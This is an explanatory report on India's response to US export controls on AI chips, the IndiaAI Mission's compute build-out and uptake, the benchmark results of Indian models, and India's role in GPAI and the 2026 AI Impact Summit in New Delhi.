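# India's position on access to frontier AI, controls on computing power and leadership of the Global South

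## How has India responded to US limits on AI chips?

### Background

India wants to buy advanced AI chips and use the strongest AI models on predictable terms. It also wants its own computing power and models, and it seeks to speak for the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania) in international AI talks. US policy affects most of these goals because American companies supply much of what India needs.

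Most AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. "Compute" is the computing power used to train and run models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and they take the most compute to train. An export control is a government rule that requires permission, normally a licence, to transfer a technology to a foreign country or person.

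American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading GPUs. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, but the US foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Most frontier models also come from American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Indian users access them on servers those companies control. The Indian government's main attempt to reduce this dependence is the IndiaAI Mission, a programme dating from March 2024 that funds compute, models, data and training.

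The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads India's AI policy, and the Ministry of External Affairs handles the diplomacy. Two trade bodies represent business, Nasscom for the technology industry as a whole and the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association (IESA) for chip and electronics companies. Much of the detailed Indian analysis of US rules comes from think tanks, which do not speak for the government.

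### The AI diffusion rule

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and to a wider set of countries it distrusted a year later. India was not the target of these restrictions, but it was covered by a new rule that the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued in January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI diffusion rule, extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every country, then relaxed it by different amounts for different countries. BIS reasoned that large clusters of chips abroad could train frontier models, and that chips could be diverted from friendly countries to hostile ones. It pointed to Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

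Commentators described the result as three tiers. Tier one consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, whose companies could generally buy the best chips without a licence after certifying that they met certain conditions. Tier three consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, for which BIS would refuse licences by default. Every other country was in tier two, including India, Switzerland, Singapore and Israel, so neither wealth nor close relations with Washington guaranteed a place in tier one. BIS said that a place in tier one depended on whether a government had measures to stop chips being diverted and whether its companies would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

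The US limits depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where its data centre was, so an Indian company with a data centre in Germany could not use the exemption open to German companies.

A tier-two buyer could get chips in several ways. For all of them, BIS measured the chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), a score that combines how many operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores a little under 16,000.

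- Small orders needed no licence. Any one buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, provided the exporter shipped directly and notified BIS.
- For larger orders BIS would presume to approve licences until the country reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. After that it would refuse them.
- The US government could raise that country cap by up to 100% if the buyer's government gave assurances about protecting the chips.
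- A data centre operator could apply for approval as a "national validated end user". Approved operators had much higher limits, which rose each quarter and did not count towards the country cap. Several could operate in one country, each with its own allowance.

The 50,000 figure was a total for 2025 to 2027, though some accounts call it an annual quota. BIS defined the allocation as a "cumulative installed base" for the whole period. The confusion may come from another passage, where BIS wrote that it would track progress by adding up the chips licensed to each destination "in a given calendar year". Only the small-order allowance renewed each year, not the allocation of 790 million.

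The cap counted performance, so it allowed fewer chips as they improved. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000...*, an analysis for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, Sahu and Rao (2025) equate 100,000 H100s with about 43,500 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At that rate, a country allowed 50,000 H100s could instead have bought roughly 22,000 B200s. The table applies the same conversion to each route and rounds the figures.

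| Route open to India | H100s | or B200s | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer | 1,700 | 740 | Each year |
| Country cap | 50,000 | 22,000 | 2025–2027 in total |
| Country cap with government assurances | 100,000 | 43,500 | 2025–2027 in total |
| One approved operator | 100,000 | 43,500 | Installed by end of 2025 |
| One approved operator | 270,000 | 117,000 | Installed by end of 2026 |
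| One approved operator | 320,000 | 139,000 | Installed by end of 2027 |

The approved-operator limits were generous, but BIS set them to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected a frontier model to need. An Indian operator that met every condition could therefore have trained very capable models, but not the most capable. This supports the charge that the rule was discriminatory better than the 50,000 cap does.

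BIS also controlled the weights (the trained parameters that determine what a model does) of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and did not newly restrict the use of frontier models through an app or a programming interface. An Indian company could therefore have kept using an American model even after India had used up its chip allowance.

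### The Indian response

At the highest level, India responded by negotiating. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met President Donald Trump at the White House on 13 February 2025, a month after the rule appeared and three months before exporters had to comply with it. In a joint statement, they launched an initiative called TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) and promised a "U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure". The roadmap was meant to bring more American-made AI infrastructure to India and to remove obstacles to financing, powering and connecting it. The statement committed the two governments to writing this plan but did not specify a number of chips.

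In April, Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, brought together officials from both countries, company representatives, lawyers and researchers to discuss what the roadmap should contain. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025), in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, report that the "predominant view in India" was that the diffusion rule would hold back US technology companies' plans to build there and make it harder to develop models in the country. TRUST was meant to promote both activities, so part of the complaint was that the US was working against its own initiative.

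An executive from a US chip company told the meeting that the limits would soon constrain India for two reasons. First, demand was moving to newer chips, for which the cap worked out at roughly 17,000 units. Second, the large American cloud companies needed a separate approval to build freely around the world, and that approval let them place no more than 7% of their total AI computing power in any one country outside tier one. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put at most 70,000 of them in India. It could have placed no more than 25% of its computing power in all such countries combined, so an Indian project would have competed for that share with projects in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

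The executive's company sells chips, so it had an obvious interest in looser rules. The participants asked for the controls to be changed, not removed. Chaudhuri and Mohanty record them as accepting that the rationale of stopping chip smuggling and the offshoring of AI training to adversaries "remains sound". They wanted lighter paperwork and caps that took account of a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States, all measures on which India would do well. The meeting also spent a good deal of time on obstacles that Washington had not caused and that removing the US cap would not have fixed: unreliable power, a shortage of transformers, slow approvals, tax, telecom licensing and India's own proposals to keep data within the country.

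Sahu and Rao had already argued, two weeks after the rule came out, that the 50,000 figure was misleading. The main route for Indian companies was approval as a validated operator, which could have allowed a single company to reach the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. The largest publicly known AI cluster at the time, xAI's Colossus, had 100,000. The IndiaAI Mission was then aiming for 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs nationwide, far fewer than one approved company could have reached.

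This matters less if Indian companies could not have got the approval, and Sahu and Rao doubted that they could. They thought it implausible that BIS would approve anyone without assurances between the two governments. Applicants would also have had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, follow physical security norms modelled on those of the US Defense Department, and free their supply chains from China. Large American cloud companies routinely meet the first requirement, but a smaller Indian operator might have struggled to do so. Staying within the limits would also have required a running conversion between types of chip, which Sahu and Rao thought Indian regulators lacked the capacity to maintain. Companies that built to American specifications would also find it expensive to switch to other hardware later.

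The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Carnegie participants were mostly concerned with what American companies could build in India, where the 7% limit was firm. Sahu and Rao counted what Indian companies could own, where the limit was high but Washington made the decision. The statement that India "could only get 50,000 chips" was wrong. India could get more, but only with American permission and on American security terms.

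### From the diffusion rule to the present rules

The approval route was never properly tested because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the bureau told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. India had objected, as had many others, including chipmakers, but that account does not single out India's objections.

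The law firm Pillsbury notes that Commerce had only issued a press release about its plan to rescind the regulation, which left companies to judge their own risk. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine the press release's legal status. The regulation had still not been repealed in early 2026. Indian buyers faced no cap in practice, but the same administration or a later one could have started enforcing the regulation.

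In January 2026, BIS eased the licensing of some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. In the same week, a presidential proclamation put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported into the United States for customers elsewhere (Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The tariff raises the price for Indian buyers whose chips pass through an American port or assembly plant, but it does not apply to chips shipped directly from Asia to India.

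In March 2026, press reports described what looked like the promised replacement. On 5 March, Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported on a document showing that US officials were considering new conditions for exports of 200,000 chips or more. The buyer's country might have to invest in AI data centres in the United States or give security guarantees. A day later, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described draft regulations that would require US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The permit requirement was more serious for India because it would also have covered purchases by universities and start-ups, while only the very largest data centre projects involve 200,000 chips.

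About a week later, on 13 March, a government website showed that Commerce had withdrawn the draft without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official said any discussions of the proposal had been preliminary.

The legal uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau acknowledges that it never enforced the rule. The rescission removed the tiers, the country caps, the approved-operator limits and the controls on model weights. Under the narrower restrictions that replace them, advanced chips need a licence if they are going to countries in BIS groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS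 sees a high risk of diversion.

India is not one of the five, and it is not in any of the three D groups. Since 2018, the United States has placed India in group A:5 with its closest export control partners. The destination therefore does not trigger a licence requirement for an ordinary sale of GPUs to an Indian-owned company for use in India, and there is no limit on quantity.

Some US restrictions still apply to chips once they are in India. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), dated 31 May, confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located, so a Chinese-owned data centre in India would need one. The November rule also covers renting computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to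 Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Now a licence is required if the parties know that a data centre, in any country, will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, a small number for a commercial data centre. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS counts linked data centres together and that the requirement can arise after the original sale if the use of the chips changes. An Indian cloud provider with large Chinese customers therefore has to check who owns them.

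The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Being listed would also damage a country's chip design industry, a field in which India has ambitions, because the same rule gives designers based in licence-requiring countries fewer ways to show that advanced chips made for them abroad fall outside the strictest controls.

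India can buy more chips than it could have under the diffusion rule, but its access is less predictable. The diffusion rule set low limits that were published three years ahead, whereas the present rules set no limit for India and give no assurance that this will last. During 2026, Washington drafted and dropped a worldwide permit system within weeks.

### Pax Silica

India also joined an American-led group. On 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, it signed Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Signatories commit to work together on those supply chains, to reduce their dependence on suppliers that might use that dependence as leverage, and to keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. The last commitment addresses the American worry about diversion, and is the sort of assurance that could have doubled India's cap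 under the old rule.

The declaration is political and creates no legal right to buy anything. It allots no chips to India and does not amend the US export regulations, which determine whether a shipment needs a licence. In June 2026 the US gave India an assurance about access to models, not chips.

Membership of Pax Silica may still help India, because it gives Indian officials a regular place to raise problems and would make it more awkward for Washington to add India to the licence list. But events since the signing suggest that membership offers little protection. Two weeks after India joined, US officials were discussing the draft that would have required permits for chip exports even to allies and partners. Singapore had signed Pax Silica before India did, and BIS still put it on the list of five in November.

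## How much computing power has India built, and is it used?

US rules no longer cap the number of chips India can buy, so the amount of compute in the country depends mostly on what Indian companies and the government will pay for. The cabinet gave the IndiaAI Mission ₹10,371.92 crore, according to the prime minister's website, PMINDIA. A crore is ten million, so this is about 104 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion, over five years. Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission* lists ₹4,563 crore (44%) for compute, about 19% each for model development and start-up finance, 2% for datasets and 0.2% for safety.

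### Bidding and prices

Private companies buy and run most of this compute. The government invites them to bid an hourly price for each type of GPU, and the lowest bid, known as L1, sets the price. Other companies can supply the same chip if they match it. MeitY opened the first round in August 2024 and had 19 bidders by the end of November, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a ministerial reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament.

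In a reply to the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025), the government put the average lowest-bid (L1) price at ₹115 per GPU per hour and said it would pay up to 40% of an approved user's bill. With the full subsidy, a user would pay about ₹69, close to the ₹65 that ministers usually quote. The government's press office, PIB, wrote in *India’s AI Moment* (2026) that more than 38,000 "high-end GPUs" were available at ₹65, but this is an average after subsidy, and the better chips cost more. Lokmat Times reported in July 2025 that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, gave parliament a price of ₹92 for an H100. The lowest bid for a B200 was ₹323, according to tender figures collected by the website veda.ng, so a user with the full subsidy would pay about ₹194.

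These prices are still low. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science found, in a study supported by Amazon's cloud business, that international cloud companies charged $3.67 to $4.10 an hour (roughly ₹320 to ₹360) for an A100, an older chip than the H100.

Getting the low price takes time. Users apply through an online portal with a short project proposal. A senior researcher who wants no subsidy and asks for at most 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours (about four days of running 50 GPUs) gets automatic approval if chips are available. A committee reviews, in batches, larger requests and all requests for a subsidy.

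### The number of GPUs

The original target was 10,000 GPUs. In the first round, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693, including 12,896 H100s, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). A second round took the total past 34,000 by the end of May 2025, according to PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The third added 3,850 chips, according to ICAI's *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*. More than 1,000 of them were Google's TPUs, AI chips of a different design, and 700 were entry-level Nvidia L4s. In March 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told parliament the total was 38,231, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

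The latest firm count is just over 38,000 GPUs, the number still listed on the government's portal in July 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026). In February, Vaishnaw had promised another 20,000 "in the coming weeks", and a trade report in June, *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, put the total at 62,000 and the longer-term goal at 200,000. But in November the ministry's website, in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, still gave the total as "more than 38 thousand", although that text may be old. Officials told Business Standard in October that the latest bidding round would add 10,000. Even if all of those arrive, the total will be about half the target of 100,000 by the end of 2026 that Outlook Respawn reports.

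At the start of 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster had more than two and a half times as many GPUs as India's public pool has now, and the largest clusters have grown since. Even this comparison overstates India's position, because a frontier developer links its chips at one site to train a single model, whereas the IndiaAI chips are spread across more than a dozen companies. Sarvam AI, the Bengaluru company behind the best-known Indian models, received 4,096 H100s. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* reported a more favourable comparison that MeitY made in 2025, which put India's capacity at nearly nine times that of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and about two-thirds of what ChatGPT ran on. That comparison set a whole country's shared pool against single companies, and it is now out of date.

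The mission's pool of chips would probably have fitted inside the old US country cap, since many of them are weaker than an H100. But private purchases would have counted towards the cap too.

### How much of the capacity is used

When ministers say GPUs have been "onboarded", they mean a company has agreed to supply them. By June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

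The best figures on use come from a letter that IndiaAI, the office running the mission, sent to its suppliers. According to veda.ng, which relays the *Economic Times* report of the letter, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. MeitY has not published these figures. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (March 2026) also reports that a fifth were in use, and attributes the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and users' shortage of money. The number of GPUs in use was below the mission's first target, although the number on offer was almost four times that target. The Centre for Society and Policy counted 22,754 GPUs allocated on the portal by November 2025, far more than the 12,638 in the letter, perhaps because the portal includes approvals that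 users had not yet taken up.

In August 2026, Prasada told Parliament that the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute, totalling 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). If 38,000 GPUs ran all year (8,760 hours), they would supply 333 million GPU-hours, so the approved hours are about 3% of one year's capacity. They would keep about 1,060 GPUs busy for a year, an average of four or five per project.

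The 3% figure almost certainly leaves out the biggest users. Sarvam was allotted 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 179 lakh GPU-hours, nearly twice the total reported to parliament for all 237 projects. The allotment looks genuine, because the reported bill of ₹246.71 crore works out to about ₹138 per GPU-hour, which is what H100s cost under the scheme. The government probably counts hours for foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many uses) separately. The Takshashila Institution estimates that more than 85% of the compute subsidy has gone to such models. The 22% in the letter is a better guide to overall use than the 3%, though it is several months older.

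Spending has also been far below plan. The mission spent ₹19 crore in 2024–25, according to the Takshashila Institution's budget figures. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut this to ₹800 crore during the year, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the mission spends all of that, it will have used about 18% of its five-year outlay after three years. By 9 February 2026 IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore, or 3.9% of the outlay, according to a parliamentary answer cited by veda.ng. The Takshashila Institution describes more than ₹1,100 crore of compute subsidy as already "disbursed", but most of that must be commitments, since IndiaAI had not received that much money. Part of the underspending follows from the scheme's design. Companies pay for the chips and the government pays a share of users' bills, so the government spends little when few people use the GPUs.

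In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government accepted suppliers' request to sell computing power anywhere in the world at commercial rates above the L1 price. This should help them stay profitable until Indian demand grows, although US rules on renting computing power to Chinese-owned companies limit whom they can serve.

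The second remedy applies to the new round of 10,000 GPUs. The government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and hand it out as users apply. Until now the companies have carried the risk that nobody would rent their chips, and the plan would move much of that risk to the state. At the earlier average price of ₹115 per GPU-hour, running 10,000 GPUs around the clock for five years would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the mission's entire allocation for compute. The government will have to buy fewer hours, get lower prices or find more money.

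Neither remedy makes approvals faster. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) describes an alternative in which users receive vouchers to spend with any cloud provider that meets common standards. Users would have to publish the resulting models and datasets. They could start work at once, but much of the money might go to Amazon and Microsoft.

### The models

According to PIB, MeitY chose 12 teams from more than 500 proposals to build foundation models, and has approved 20 models from these teams. Twelve of the models are large multimodal models, which handle images or speech as well as text, and eight are small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and BharatGen has released several multilingual ones. Gnani.AI has released a speech model and Avataar AI a video generator.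 Officials said in Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) that other teams, including Fractal and Tech Mahindra, expect to release theirs over the next 12 to 15 months.

The two Sarvam models are the clearest product of the public compute. Sarvam adapted its previous model from one by the French company Mistral, but it trained these two from scratch, entirely in India, on GPUs supplied through the mission. Both are open-weight. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (April 2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports their scores on the company's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

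| Open-weight models of about 100 billion parameters | Score | Open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 28 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3 30B | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3 32B | 17 |
| **Sarvam 105B** | **18** | **Sarvam 30B** | **12** |

Sarvam's earlier model scored 8, so the new models are a large improvement. They also use fewer of their parameters at a time than the rivals in the table, which makes them cheaper to run. The 105-billion-parameter model did better than GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 on tasks where a model has to act in several steps. But it scored only 1.5% on a hard test of coding and computer use, against 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air, and it often gave false answers to factual questions instead of declining to answer. The index does not test Indian languages,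 where the mission's models are meant to be most useful.

In November 2026 an official told Business Standard that some of the domestic models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name a model or a test, and the independent scores do not support this as a general claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51 when version 4.0 of the index came out, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. If Sarvam's scores are on the same version, its larger model scored about 35% of GPT-5.2's total, and frontier models have improved since.

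On a single test, 80% of a rival's score is easy to reach. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* reports that the company's model scored 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nobody can score more than 100%, so the model has at least 78.7% of any rival's score. The same results put it ahead of gpt-oss-120B on one hard mathematics test, 69.1 to 51.0. The government's statement in February that many Indian models were "rated better across multiple parameters" is therefore defensible for selected tests against models of similar size, but not against frontier models.

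### The argument over a national frontier effort

The government's economists doubt that India should try to close this gap. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, part of the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey of January 2026, says that "pursuing scale for its own sake is neither efficient nor necessary". A few large firms dominate frontier development and bid up the price of what it needs, and export restrictions on the best chips make catching up harder. The economists call the fiscal cost "prohibitive" and think the approach itself is becoming unsustainable because of the electricity, water and capital it consumes. They would spend the money on smaller systems for particular sectors, built on open models. They accept that most countries may then be mainly users of AI, while a few shape its direction and prices.

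The investment figures support their argument about cost. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts American investment at about 50 times India's, and the IndiaAI Mission's $1.2 billion over five years would hardly change that ratio.

The case for building frontier models in India is mainly about security, since a sector-specific system built on someone else's model still depends on access to that model or its successors. In India Education Diary's *AI Sovereignty needs R&D focus* (2026), the consultancy Primus Partners argues that reliance on foreign models could create strategic vulnerabilities. It proposes letting companies direct their mandatory social responsibility spending to research, which it says could raise ₹4,000 crore. The security argument became stronger in mid-2026, when the United States restricted access to some frontier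 models, but it shows only that dependence is risky, not that India could build a competitive frontier model at a price it can afford. Sarvam's results suggest that India is still a long way from doing so.

Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that both sides pay too much attention to chips. He says compute gets cheaper every year without public money, while good data in India's many languages will not appear unless someone pays for it. Datasets get only 2% of the mission's outlay, which supports his argument. But the falling price is for reaching a fixed level of ability, and frontier developers keep buying more compute as it gets cheaper. His argument is therefore stronger for services such as translation or farm advice than for keeping up with the strongest models.

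Government policy contains some of each position. Vaishnaw said in November 2026 that India wanted to be "the application capital of the world", which is close to the Survey's advice. There is also a proposal for a ₹20,000 crore National Frontier AI and Compute Fund, nearly twice the size of the whole IndiaAI Mission. By September it was advanced enough that KBS Sidhu, a retired Punjab official, asked for a share for his state, the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported. It remains a proposal, and a larger fund would not by itself produce more compute, because the government has spent so little of the existing budget.

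### Dependence on foreign chips

The companies in the scheme use chips from the American firms Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. Prasada told parliament in March 2026 that GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country", according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). The software that runs on these chips is also largely foreign.

Vaishnaw said on 6 November 2026 that the government was still finalising the roadmap for an Indian-designed GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The GPU would need a factory capable of making it, which for now probably means one in Taiwan, within reach of US controls. India has approved 12 semiconductor manufacturing projects and three have begun commercial production, but that does not mean they can make advanced GPUs.

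The build-out makes India less dependent on American AI services, because an Indian company that runs an open-weight or Indian model on GPUs in India can keep working if an American developer withdraws its service. This is part of what Indian officials mean by sovereign AI: models and infrastructure that a country controls and that no foreign government can switch off. But the protection lasts only as long as the hardware. Sahdev expects a GPU to be outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight, and India would then need the US government to approve a replacement, or at least to continue not to block it.

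## How has India sought to speak for the Global South on AI?

### The Global Partnership on AI

India first argued for wider access to AI at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that started work in June 2020. India and Mexico were the only middle-income countries among its 15 founding members. Ministers from member countries met in New Delhi in December 2023, shortly before India began its 2024 term as lead chair.

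India wanted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to help countries obtain the resources needed for AI research. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), ministers backed Indian plans for projects promoting "equitable access to critical resources", including computing power, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. They also promised to seek a more diverse membership, with a focus on low- and middle-income countries, and made farming a new priority. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior IT minister, told reporters that the declaration was meant to make the benefits of AI available to all countries, including the Global South, according to Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). The ministers did not use the term "Global South" in the declaration, and no government promised computing power or money.

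In July 2024 the ministers met in New Delhi again and merged GPAI with the AI work of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries. The merged body kept the GPAI name. The terms in GPAI (2024) gave every member an equal part in decisions, whether or not it belonged to the OECD. This was a gain for India, which is not an OECD member. But the merged body bases its work on the OECD's recommendation on AI, which OECD countries adopted in 2019 without India. The merger was also hard to reconcile with the ministers' promise, seven months earlier, to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity".

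India's two requests were less successful. The 2024 declaration refers to digital divides but does not mention access to computing power or datasets. GPAI grew from 29 members in December 2023 to 44 countries, the figure in CEMCA's *India GPAI Student Community Launched*. That growth came from the merger, since the 44 are the OECD's 38 members plus six other GPAI countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore). Senegal was still the only African member. Admission requires consensus, so any existing member can block an applicant.

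### The AI Impact Summit

India reached a much larger audience when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 February 2026. Britain started this series of summits in 2023 with a closed meeting at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier models, and Seoul and Paris hosted the next two. India's summit was the first in the Global South, as the government's Press Information Bureau stressed beforehand, and anyone could attend.

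*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie India essay collection, reports that about 600,000 people attended the summit, including 22 heads of state or government. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives a figure of 300,000 and describes the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said the government had deliberately made the summit open to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI.

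The agenda also changed under India, from the earlier hosts' focus on building and governing frontier models safely to how countries could obtain AI and use it in farming, health, education and government. Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in each summit's declaration and found that they had declined.

| Summit | References to AI safety | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
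| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

References to safety had already fallen by more than half in Paris, and during 2025 both Britain and the United States dropped the word from the names of their AI safety institutes. India took this shift further. Its working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI".

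### The text of the declaration

The declaration has seven pillars, which India called chakras. Most pillars have at least one initiative, and the endorsing governments describe almost all of these initiatives as voluntary.

| Pillar | Attached initiative |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons |
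| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge and practices |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on AI infrastructure |

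The first pillar comes closest to India's own concerns. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments recognise the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". The word "develop" matters because it implies that poorer countries could produce AI as well as buy it. But no government undertakes to sell, share or pay for anything. The declaration also contains no reference to chips, export controls or limits on the use of models, so a government that endorsed it could still refuse a chip licence without contradicting it.

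National sovereignty appears once, in the preamble, where governments agree to build a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". The phrase limits what cooperation can require of any government, though it could easily be read as support for sovereign AI. It protects both India's freedom to regulate AI as it chooses and the United States' freedom to decide who may buy American chips. The passage on the Charter has a similar limit, "while respecting national laws", which include US export controls.

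### What the initiatives provide

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework for widening access to basic AI resources and supporting local innovation. Singh and colleagues report 25 endorsements from countries and international organisations, while Kulkarni (2026), in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, reports 22 countries. On either count, about three-quarters of those that endorsed the declaration did not endorse the Charter, the document most directly concerned with access, even though it is voluntary.

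Before the summit, the Financial Times reported that India would seek agreement on a "global AI commons", which could have meant shared computing power or models. Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission, said it meant "creating a repository of use cases", according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit India pushes for a global AI commons*. The resulting Global AI Impact Commons is a website describing AI projects that have produced results. Each entry follows a standard format and lists the money, staff and technology another country would need to copy the project. One covers Adalat AI, whose software is used in Indian courts and is being piloted in Africa, where several countries share India's common law tradition. The site could help a ministry avoid repeating others' mistakes, but it concentrates on successes. Singh and colleagues want it to include failures too.

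The Trusted AI Commons is meant to collect tests, benchmarks and good practices for making AI systems reliable. It could help governments that cannot afford to develop their own tests, but it does not give them access to models they might want to test.

The declaration provides no money for any of the three. In April, Singh and colleagues wrote that the Impact Commons still needed a permanent institution and stable funding to avoid becoming an unreliable archive. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the organisers' list of results, consists of documents such as charters, frameworks and guidance notes. The Impact Commons has published entries that officials elsewhere can use, but there is little public evidence that the other two have done much since February, and none that the Charter has delivered chips, cloud credits or funding to a poorer country.

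### Who endorsed the declaration

Published totals for the countries and organisations that joined the declaration range from 86 to 92. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) gives a total of 88 when the government released the declaration on 21 February. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks this down into 86 countries and two international organisations. More governments then joined, and by the second half of March New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, gave a total of 91. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some later accounts wrongly describe all 92 as countries.

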